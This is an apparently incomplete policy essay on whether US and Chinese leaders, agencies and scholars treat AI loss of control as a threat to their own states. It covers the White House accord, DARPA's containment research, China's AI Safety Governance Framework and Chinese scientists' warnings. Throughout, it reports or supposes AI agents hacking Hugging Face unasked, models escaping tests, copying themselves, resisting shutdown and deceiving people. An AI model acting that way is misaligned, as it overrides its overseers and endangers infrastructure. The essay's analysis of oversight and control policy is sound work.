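In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down. Two days later Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On September 14 he said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump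 dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

A smart president could help against a hostile country or a reckless company. But a president can only order a shutdown after learning that something is wrong, and OpenAI's agents had been attacking Hugging Face for eight days before OpenAI began to investigate. If people had lost control of a system, the order also might not work.

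Vance gave a fuller answer on September 29, after a White House meeting with technology executives. He complained of "doomerism" and said many Americans imagine Skynet seizing nuclear weapons while robots kill people. "That's just not gonna happen", he said, as reported in IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). But he worried about careless developers whose products hurt people, and he called hacking the most obvious harmful use of advanced models so far.

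Vance dismissed Skynet, the most extreme version of the danger, without giving a reason why it was impossible. A system that shut down the power grid and resisted removal would be out of control even if it never touched a nuclear weapon. Vance takes hacking most seriously, but he described it as misuse. Nobody had told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to break in, so hacking has also produced the best evidence for the loss of control he dismisses.

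Some officials distrust the people giving the warnings. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump and his allies regard calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. Vance argued similarly in Paris in February 2025, in a speech that the Action Plan quotes, that burdensome regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company could gain from rules that stop others from catching up. It is a reason to check what Amodei and Altman say against the views of people who don't own AI companies, and many independent scientists have given the same warning.

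### Confidence in American companies

Vance wants developers to take responsibility for their products instead of asking the government to regulate them. He expects competition and existing product liability law to provide much of the protection, and would add rules later if these fail. He also says that careful rules can make people safer without stopping innovation.

Liability works well for ordinary products. If a faulty heater burns down a house, the manufacturer pays, and other manufacturers have a reason to improve their heaters. But the payment comes only after the harm, and no AI company could compensate the country for the loss of its power grid. In the worst case, nobody would be left to sue. Vance also regards competition as a safeguard, whereas in the loss-of-control argument it is one of the causes of the danger.

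On the day of Vance's remarks, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of protection:

1. Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and use, and make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
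2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The first layer deals with AI that does things nobody asked it to do. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed cases of their models reaching systems outside a test. Trump signed a document that treats unintended behavior as a practical problem about two weeks after he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings.

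But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company could follow all of it and still develop AI as fast as it liked. An auditor who found that a model was escaping its controls would report to the company's board, which might be reluctant to stop a project worth billions of dollars. The signers allowed that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

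### Fear of losing the lead

Trump gave another reason when he met Xi Jinping in Washington that month. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the usual argument that America cannot risk stopping because China will not stop.

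Like the believer in the two-state game, a president could take the danger seriously and still make this argument. But Trump had also called warnings about AI safety a hoax, and Geo News' *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) noted that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

If Trump mainly fears losing the lead, a treaty that reliably held China back might persuade him to slow down. But if he thinks the danger is imaginary, he would have little reason to want that treaty, because he would be giving up a race he expected to win and getting nothing he valued in return.

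### What the security agencies do

Most of the agencies' work on AI concerns foreign countries or people who misuse AI. The table shows the main tasks that the Action Plan and Congress have given the agencies.

| Body | Main task | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center | Test advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons; check foreign AI for hidden "backdoors" and other malicious behavior | Misuse and foreign AI |
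| Intelligence agencies | Collect intelligence on advanced AI projects abroad; help compare how quickly the United States and its rivals adopt AI | Rivals |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Lead research on making AI understandable, controllable and hard to attack | The AI itself, and attackers |
| AI Futures Steering Committee, in the Defense Department | Study how AGI might develop, when it might arrive and how close rivals are | Rivals, and possibly the AI itself |
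| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Add AI to the government's instructions for responding to cyber incidents | Attacks and breakdowns |

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute under Biden. Caleb Withers of CNAS writes that it was unclear at first whether the institute would survive under Trump, and that the Action Plan gave it a central role in testing for national security risks. CAISI's experts could also test whether a model tries to escape supervision, but the plan does not include this among the specific dangers it asks them to look for.

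DARPA has come closest to the loss-of-control argument. DARPA's *AI Forge* (June 2026) calls it "a critical technical and national security challenge" to keep AI controllable as it becomes more capable and autonomous. The program, which DARPA runs with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, gives university researchers access to advanced models and computing power. It asks them to design containment systems on the assumption that an AI agent may not be trustworthy, because it may have learned goals that differ from its operators'.

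These concerns extend well beyond one research office. DARPA drew up its list of problems after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA is also less confident than Vance in what companies will do without help. It says that industry underfunds the special problems of national security AI because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA's stated goal is still "American AI dominance", with systems that are as secure and reliable as they are capable.

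Congress initiated the steering committee through the annual defense law, which gave the secretary of defense until April 1, 2026, to set it up (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together, and DefenseScoop (2025) listed the second-in-command of each armed service among the other members. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes the committee's purpose as preparing the Defense Department for advanced AI and AGI.

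Such senior members could get the military to take loss of control seriously, but they could also conclude that the United States must hurry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says the committee must assess how AGI might develop and how close adversaries and competitors are to it. There is little public evidence of what the committee has done. Because Congress required it, its existence is better evidence of what lawmakers want than of what the Pentagon believes. The same is true of the "AGI Preparedness Initiative" proposed for the Pentagon in an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

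The intelligence agencies are even less likely to notice a danger at home. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS points out that they usually look abroad while the Commerce Department looks at American technology, and that the government rarely combines the two. Both could easily miss an American company losing control of its own system. Ro Khanna requested an assessment of American readiness from the director of national intelligence, which would help to prevent that.

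### Is there a plan for an emergency?

The Action Plan calls for "prudent planning" to limit damage to critical services and ensure an immediate response "if systems fail". It tells agencies to train response teams for AI incidents, revise their instructions and share information about vulnerabilities. Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed this, recalling that a couple of major accidents had undone decades of progress in nuclear energy. Her colleague Morgan Peirce thought the measures were not enough for an AI-related cyber emergency and wanted the government and companies to write joint plans and rehearse them.

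These preparations suit a breakdown or an ordinary cyberattack better than an AI system that resists being stopped. If a system copied itself from a company's data center to thousands of other computers, officials would need to know whether they could disconnect networks that hospitals depend on, and who could order private companies to switch off their machines. They would also have to find every copy and decide how much to tell other governments, including China's, whose computers might be infected too. The plan's section on incident response settles none of this. The government may have secret plans that do, but a company that has never seen them could lose hours working out whom to call.

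### Officials who speak of shared risk

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has sounded more concerned than Trump or Vance. In a November 2026 speech about talks with China, he spoke of guarding against shared risks and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". By calling the risks shared, he included the United States among the countries in danger. His remark about human judgment also suggests he thinks humans could lose command.

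Still, Bessent treats the danger mainly as part of managing relations with China. He wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", meaning the two governments. He also expected them to keep competing, according to The Straits Times. By "superintelligence" he meant AI in general, so he may have been thinking largely of today's models. A proposal to address the danger at home, even if China did nothing, would be a stronger sign that he feared losing control of American AI.

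Former officials can speak more freely. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book against building superintelligence. He doubted that AI would lead to human extinction, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination and favored precautions against the worst outcomes. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios shortly before leaving office in January 2025 that AI could lead to catastrophe. Both took the danger more seriously than Trump does, but Sullivan, who had access to the country's secrets, still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

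### How far has the administration gone?

The first level of acceptance is admitting the risk, which Trump and Vance have not done in their own statements. The accord Trump signed does admit it, because it refers to a model hacking into outside systems against its developer's wishes, which is a mild case of losing control. Bessent also admits the risk. DARPA is close to the second level because it calls control a national security challenge, but it does not say that an American superintelligence could endanger the United States.

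The officials' jobs may partly explain these differences. DARPA has to produce AI that soldiers can rely on, so it cannot ignore the ways AI might disobey them. Bessent needs subjects that he and his Chinese counterparts can agree on. Trump and Vance speak to voters and investors, and Trump has made American dominance in AI a large part of the legacy he wants.

The third level would require changing the policy on racing, and that decision would be largely Trump's. He has been more flexible in practice than his language suggests. In the last week of September he agreed with Xi to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and then signed the accord with the companies. But neither step required the United States to slow down, and he chose to protect the American lead when he had to weigh it against new guardrails.

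## Do Chinese officials treat loss of control as a threat to China's own security?

Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under control more readily than Trump or Vance do. President Xi Jinping has said several times that AI must always stay under human control. It is harder to tell whether he thinks a Chinese system could endanger China, because the Chinese Communist Party defines national security very broadly and its officials use the word "controllable" for chips and chatbots as well as for AI systems that might escape human control.

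### A concept of security with the party at its center

Xi introduced the party's "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观) in 2014, and China wrote it into its National Security Law the following year. The approach's top priority is political security (政治安全), which mainly means keeping the party in power and protecting the socialist system. It also covers many lower-ranked kinds of security, from food and finance to the deep sea. Officials listed 11 kinds in 2014 and now list about 20, including AI.

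The Chinese concept of security covers dangers that begin at home and involve no enemy, so it can accommodate an escaped AI system more easily than American security thinking, which focuses mostly on enemies. The party also has its own reason to worry. It doesn't tolerate independent centers of power in China, and a superintelligence that took orders from nobody would be one. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control.

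But putting political security first can also make superintelligence a lower priority. If a chatbot tells millions of people about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the party sees immediate damage to political security, even though engineers can switch the chatbot off. A much more capable system might satisfy censors by repeating every party slogan correctly while it copies itself to servers abroad.

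The vocabulary makes official texts easy to misread.

| Chinese term | Translation | What officials use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 失控 | Loss of control | AI that people can no longer direct or stop, but also weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists |
| 可控 | Controllable | AI that behaves predictably and stays within official limits, including limits on content |
| 自主可控 | Autonomously controllable | Chips and software that China can produce without foreign suppliers |
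| 安全 | Safety or security | Protection from faulty technology, and protection from enemies |

"Autonomously controllable" is the term most likely to mislead an English reader. It means that Washington can't cut off the supply, but it sounds like a promise to restrain autonomous machines.

### From the 2023 initiative to the Politburo

The Chinese academics Liu and Xu (2025) recount that China published its Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) in October 2023, at a forum for countries in its Belt and Road investment program. The initiative asks developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control (始终处于人类控制之下), which was the first international appearance of China's best-known phrase about controlling AI. It also complains about American policy, opposing technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. The United States had tightened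 its limits on chip exports to China the day before.

Xi spoke to a domestic audience on April 25, 2025, when the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he warned that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控).

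These remarks take up one paragraph of the summary. Most of the rest is about winning "superiority in the field of AI", and Xi used 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") for the chips and software he wanted China to master. He didn't specify which risks he meant, so his listeners could have thought of deepfakes, unemployment or runaway machines. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that "safe, reliable, and controllable" was not a new phrase, but it took the session as a strong signal that the top leaders were paying more attention to AI safety as well as to development.

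### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Technical officials have been much more specific. On September 15, 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. One, TC260, writes technical standards, and the other responds to computer emergencies. Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories contributed. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) describes the first version, from September 2024, as a way to carry out the 2023 initiative. That version already raised the possibility of AI competing with people for control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

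Version 2.0 adds a governance principle, trustworthy application and the prevention of loss of control (可信应用、防范失控). An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". It also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" (an emergency stop) for "extreme situations".

An emergency stop is a sensible precaution for an AI system that runs a factory or trades shares, but a superintelligence might copy itself elsewhere before anyone used the stop. The framework also uses "loss of control" to describe knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons reaching extremists, which is misuse. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore exaggerate how much the drafters worry about rogue AI.

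Some people around the framework do worry about loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the new version brought existential risks into policy, including AI "evolving uncontrollable behavior". China Daily (2025) quoted another commentary, which the Cyberspace Administration published on its website. In it, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. This is the closest the official record comes to calling loss of control a threat to China itself, but Wang is a researcher, and a regulator can publish an essay without adopting all of it as policy.

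Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience. Beijing released it during a national cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, where Chinese officials presented a vaguer plan for international cooperation. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese technical standards. The framework does have an official English translation, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* shows that the Cyberspace Administration's announcement links it to the global initiative. But Sheehan and Singer's argument is convincing, and it makes the framework better evidence of what Chinese regulators think than any of Xi's speeches abroad.

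### Emergency planning and the five-year plan

China's national emergency response plan, which the central authorities revised in early 2025, lists AI security (人工智能安全) alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. An emergency plan is useful evidence because it assigns work to officials at home and does little to win goodwill abroad. But "AI security" could refer to a fake video that starts a bank run as easily as to an AI agent that nobody can stop. These call for different preparations, since police and censors can deal with the video, while the agent might require engineers to disconnect data centers in several provinces at once.

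The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, leaves a similar question open. Caixin (2026) reported that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, linked better AI governance to the plan's program for modernizing the national security system (国家安全体系和能力现代化). That makes AI a matter for the security services as well as the economic ministries. The plan is also supposed to speed up AI development. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) quoted the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer, Wu Dong, as saying that China would continue to prioritize AI development throughout the period.

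### What worries the Ministry of State Security

Chen's ministry runs China's main civilian intelligence service and hunts for spies and subversion at home. His article appeared on September 13, 2026, in a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration publishes. The Chinese text on the financial site JRJ (2026) lists six dangers:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumors, which threatens political, institutional and ideological security (政治安全、制度安全、意识形态安全).
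2. AI makes hacking cheaper and faster. Chen named two American systems, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users send sensitive data to foreign AI products.
4. Countries that lead in AI use "national security" as an excuse to keep technology from others.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions strain public order and leave it unclear who is responsible.
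6. AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

Chen's list does not include loss of control by the builder. Under the third danger, he mentioned popular open-source agents nicknamed "lobsters" (龙虾), but he was worried that somebody could take over a user's device remotely or leak the user's data. His point about opaque algorithms is closer to loss of control, since engineers who don't understand a system will struggle to control it, but he raised it as a problem of bias, trust and legal responsibility. ChinaTechNews nevertheless cited his article as part of China's response to AI escaping human control, which makes Chen sound more worried about rogue AI than his list does.

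The omission is striking because the minister was writing two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and during a worldwide argument about slowing down AI. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site relaying a Bloomberg report, noted that the article did not mention the American companies' calls for a slowdown. That May, a think tank linked to Chen's own ministry had warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, so the idea was familiar in his circle.

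Chen's remedies would help against several dangers. He wanted stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and specific laws on AI research, development and use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The monitoring platform might well detect an escaped agent. He also wanted more research on chips and software, and in the translation by Cowhig (2026) he called AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers. He described security as "the baseline requirement" but innovation as "the primary driving force".

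### Who is in charge, and what must developers do?

The Cyberspace Administration has the strongest claim to the issue because it oversees the bodies that wrote the framework and enforces most of the rules on AI services. The Ministry of State Security deals with spies and enemies. The Foreign Ministry led China's side in the 2024 talks with the United States, with support from the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries for science and industry, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory could concern all of them, and it isn't obvious which would take charge in the first few hours.

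Few of the many duties placed on developers come from fear of losing control. Sheehan and Singer found that control over politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons. The framework itself is guidance. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China that took effect that November, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means that it is a recommended standard, and it deals largely with training data and the content that services produce.

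The 2023 regulation on generative AI has a more important gap, because it exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The regulation would therefore not cover a Chinese company that ran an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, although general laws against hacking would still apply.

Regulators may be starting to close such gaps. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard that would grade AI systems by their intelligence, their use and the scale of that use. A high grade for intelligence could eventually bring stricter duties for the most capable models. ChinaTechNews reports that Beijing is also turning the principle of human control into rules for AI agents, which would leave decisions to the user. Those would be closer to rules based on loss of control. They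 would be useful against an agent that deletes files without asking, but much less so against one that had learned to hide what it was doing.

At a conference in November 2025, officials including Vice Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng called for legal "red lines" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, China Daily reported. Ten months later, Chen was still asking for faster progress on specific laws.

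### Xi's words in Washington

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control. In the same point of the speech, according to Xinhua's summary *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials usually direct that complaint at American restrictions on chips and technology, though their own party's concept of national security is also broad, with about 20 parts.

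Xi used the phrase again at the White House on September 24, when he said at the arrival ceremony that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". In his talks with Trump, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he proposed joint work against the misuse of AI and said the two sides should use their strengths in AI instead of "guarding against each other".

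The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) called this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and contrasted Xi's openness to limits with Trump's resistance. The contrast is real, but Xi was repeating what China had said since 2023, before AI agents had attacked anyone, so his words can't show that the events of that summer changed his mind. He also did not say that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of its own system.

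### Is Beijing afraid for itself?

The record is consistent with two readings. In one, Chinese leaders understand that an uncontrolled system could endanger the party and the country, and are slowly adapting their policy to that risk. In the other, they talk about control mainly because doing so makes China look responsible abroad, justifies supervision at home and supports the case against American chip restrictions.

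There is plenty of evidence that the language of AI risk is useful to Chinese diplomats. In May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, China's ambassador in Washington proposed that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. At the 2024 talks, Chinese diplomats objected strongly to American chip controls. In Geopolitechs' view, they treated AI much as they had treated climate change, as a subject that could help stabilize relations.

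All of this is consistent with sincere fear. A government that feared losing control of AI would also raise the matter with Washington, because the first system to escape might be American. It could also dislike chip controls for economic reasons. And it could want control at home and still fear rogue AI, since the Communist Party would lose more than most governments if an AI became independent of it.

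But the party doesn't seem to regard AI mainly as a danger to its rule. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on governing the internet. The translators' introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) suggests that Xi sees AI more as a help to the party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. That may make him slower to see AI as a rival. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that Beijing thinks of AI as something like electricity or the car, "ultimately manageable through regulation". He added that recent incidents had moved AI up the government's list of priorities.

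Some of the concern is also about American AI systems. Chen named two American models as hacking threats and no Chinese ones. If officials feared only that an American system might escape and damage Chinese power stations, they would want the United States to slow down but would see no reason for China to do the same.

Better evidence would come from sacrifices that bring China no diplomatic benefit. For example, the government could require DeepSeek or Alibaba to test unreleased models for the ability to copy themselves or resist shutdown, and delay those that failed. It could also rehearse an emergency caused by a Chinese laboratory, with no foreign enemy involved. If Washington lifted its chip controls and Xi kept asking for limits on AI, he would probably mean it, but if he lost interest, the language would have been mostly for bargaining. Private conversations among Chinese officials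 would be stronger evidence than any of this, so Ro Khanna's request for an American intelligence assessment was a good idea.

The evidence so far is mixed. The experts who advise the Cyberspace Administration seem sincerely worried about losing control of AI, and they have included that concern in a document meant for Chinese officials and companies. The top leaders have endorsed the general principle, but the security minister focused on enemies when he described the dangers to China in detail.

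### How far has Beijing gone?

China has clearly reached the first level of acceptance, which is admitting that loss of control is a risk. It has done so in an official framework as well as in speeches, and more plainly than the White House has.

The second level, calling loss of control a threat to one's own state, fits a few advisers better than the government. Wang Yingchun's commentary calls it that, and the emergency plan might too, depending on what its drafters meant by AI security. Xi and Chen do not in the speeches and the article described here, where Xi speaks of a responsibility to all humanity and Chen of threats to China that come from people.

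There is little sign that China has reached the third level, changing its policy on racing because of the danger. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out an "AI Plus" program to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk in both its actions and its statements.

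The third level is also harder to apply to China than to the United States. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, they have less to give up by not racing, and their restraint may come from different priorities rather than fear. That restraint might not last if they decided that superintelligence was possible and that the Americans were close to it. AI Plus is bringing AI into policing, disaster response and city management, so a system that escaped control could do more damage to the Chinese state, even if it was far from superintelligent.

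## What do Chinese scientists, security scholars and AI companies say?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have warned about losing control of AI in much stronger terms than Xi Jinping has. Some run state-backed laboratories or help write technical standards, so their views could affect policy. But they nearly always describe a danger to humanity, and they seldom discuss how a Chinese laboratory might endanger China.

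### A danger to humanity

Zeng Yi, who directs a center on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. Zeng later said a superintelligence would see people the way people see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, warned in 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough.

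MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects these statements. MIRI wants governments to coordinate on AI and chose quotations that make China look like a willing partner. The memo is good evidence that prominent scientists hold these views, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. MIRI also counts Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, among those worried about superhuman AI. But it quotes Xue only as saying that international agreements on AI are fragmented and not effective enough, which someone could believe without fearing superintelligence.

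Some Chinese scientists have signed warnings with Western colleagues. In 2023 Zeng signed the extinction warning that ControlAI shows to British lawmakers. That same year, Zeng and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

A Chinese official could agree with all of this and still want China to keep racing until other countries stopped. Scientists may also find it safer to talk about the danger to humanity, because saying that a Chinese laboratory might ruin China would mean criticizing both the laboratory and the officials who supervise it.

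### Disagreement about the remedy

Huang expects AGI in about 2045 and hopes that it will become the "guardian" of human civilization. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he never withdrew his support for the pause, but said in 2025 that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. This is close to the view of Americans who want better defenses without slowing AI development.

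Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to improve at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. A laboratory that followed this rule could not race by spending less time on safety, but it could still develop AI very quickly if its safety research kept up. It would also need a way to measure safety, which is harder than measuring how well a model writes software.

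Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, is more concerned with the present. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks were unreliable and hard to understand, and he had in mind problems such as biased algorithms and deepfakes. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

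None of the three dismisses the danger, but Logogram chose them partly because they often speak about safety, so its survey would have missed the doubters. Scientists who think superintelligence is a fantasy may not discuss it. In the May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, host Jordan Schneider said the idea of existential risk had spread much less in China than in Berkeley.

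Public statements by Chinese experts need careful reading, because the experts avoid contradicting the party and sometimes repeat messages from officials. They can speak more freely on subjects on which the leadership is undecided. Logogram drew mostly on Chinese-language speeches and articles for Chinese audiences, so the scientists were probably not trying mainly to impress foreigners. Some may still want to look farsighted to their peers.

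### Security scholars and the race

Scholars of international relations write more about rivalry with the United States. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. One of its researchers, Sun Chenghao, lists loss of control over advanced AI among the dangers neither country can handle alone. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) suggests that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. This comes close to calling loss of control a threat to China, though Sun doesn't say that it could begin in a Chinese laboratory.

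Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, describes the rivalry as a security dilemma. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) asks the two countries to discuss how to prevent existential risks and keep AI under human control. In a later essay, she worries that one government could mistake a malfunction for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power station, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it.

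Qi Haotian, another contributor to the center's 2026 collection, warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security", though he is writing about military AI rather than loss of control. Like Rendall and colleagues, he worries about rushed decisions and exposed nuclear forces, and he adds that a weaker country might feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. He considers the situation worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each side wants to gain an advantage, not just protect what it has.

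Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai describes two routes to AGI in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In Lu's account, the United States relies on a few companies to make ever more powerful models, while China spreads AI through its factories and public services. Lu thinks China's route is slower and less predictable but easier to control. Anyone who accepts this will probably see the race to superintelligence as an American problem, although a system that runs thousands of factories could also be hard to switch off.

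### Little reaction to MAIM

MAIM has attracted little attention in China. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, analyzed more than 60 Chinese media items about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Only six covered "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, while "AI 2027" and an essay by Dario Amodei each received more than 20. A state-backed think tank discussed the MAIM paper, but it is hard to find a detailed public reply from any leading Chinese security scholar. Duff suggests that deterrence between the United States and China is a more sensitive subject than the future of AI and interests technology readers less.

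This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals telling each other which projects they would attack. Chinese officials may be studying the idea in private, but that would not reassure an American government trying to guess Beijing's red lines.

Chinese editors also tend to remove the politics from Western warnings. Duff found that only 43 percent of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. One large financial site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that called the Chinese Communist Party a threat. Duff thinks individual editors made most of these cuts without instructions from the state. Many of their readers therefore learn that AI might escape human control without learning why a race between governments would make that more likely.

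The word "deterrence" could cause further confusion. In The Star's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University explained that China's military research institutes use the word both for stopping a rival from doing something and for forcing a rival to do something. Jiang was discussing nuclear weapons, but MAIM also combines the two, since its supporters want to discourage automated AI research and make rivals accept inspections. An American might therefore describe the policy as defensive, while a Chinese officer might understand it as a demand.

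Some Chinese military writers are also more worried about cyberattacks than Hendrycks and colleagues are. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating* reports that analysts at the National University of Defense Technology think attacks that paralyze nuclear weapons systems could increase the pressure to use those weapons. Sabotaging an AI model's training is a much smaller act. But if hackers shut down a power plant that supplied both a data center and a military headquarters, China might not be sure which was the target.

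### Do Chinese scholars trust the American argument?

Xiao writes that China sees American export controls and investment restrictions as attempts to contain its AI industry and preserve American hegemony. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan wrote in May 2026 that China would not be brought "passively" under safety rules that Washington had written alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange.

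A Fudan University research center's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) examined Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks on AI guardrails that month. It says he wanted to talk from a position of strength, keep models away from "non-state actors" and spread American values through global AI rules. The analysts inferred that his proposal was meant to stop criminals and terrorists rather than restrain governments. They called chip sales the easiest way to test whether each side was sincere.

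Popular commentators are harsher. In July Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, called Trump's interest in AI talks a maneuver before the midterm elections and predicted "toothless" agreements, according to Asia Times (2026). Chen also accused Washington of seeking rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. But SOAS's *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals About China's Foreign Policy* (2026) advises foreigners not to treat the loudest commentary as the Chinese view, since Chinese analysts have professional reasons to write as they do. The Fudan analysis is better evidence of what specialists think, though it too was published in English for foreign readers.

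These writers doubt Washington's motives more than they doubt the danger. In one essay, Xiao both accuses the United States of containment and calls for talks on existential risk. The Trump administration has mostly talked about leadership and misuse, so Chinese scholars have little basis for judging whether it sincerely fears losing control. They more often hear the argument from researchers and company executives, some of whom, like Amodei, also support tighter chip controls. Even so, the Chinese technology site AI Era summarized Amodei's essay sympathetically and called him "gentle and elegant".

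### What the companies want to build

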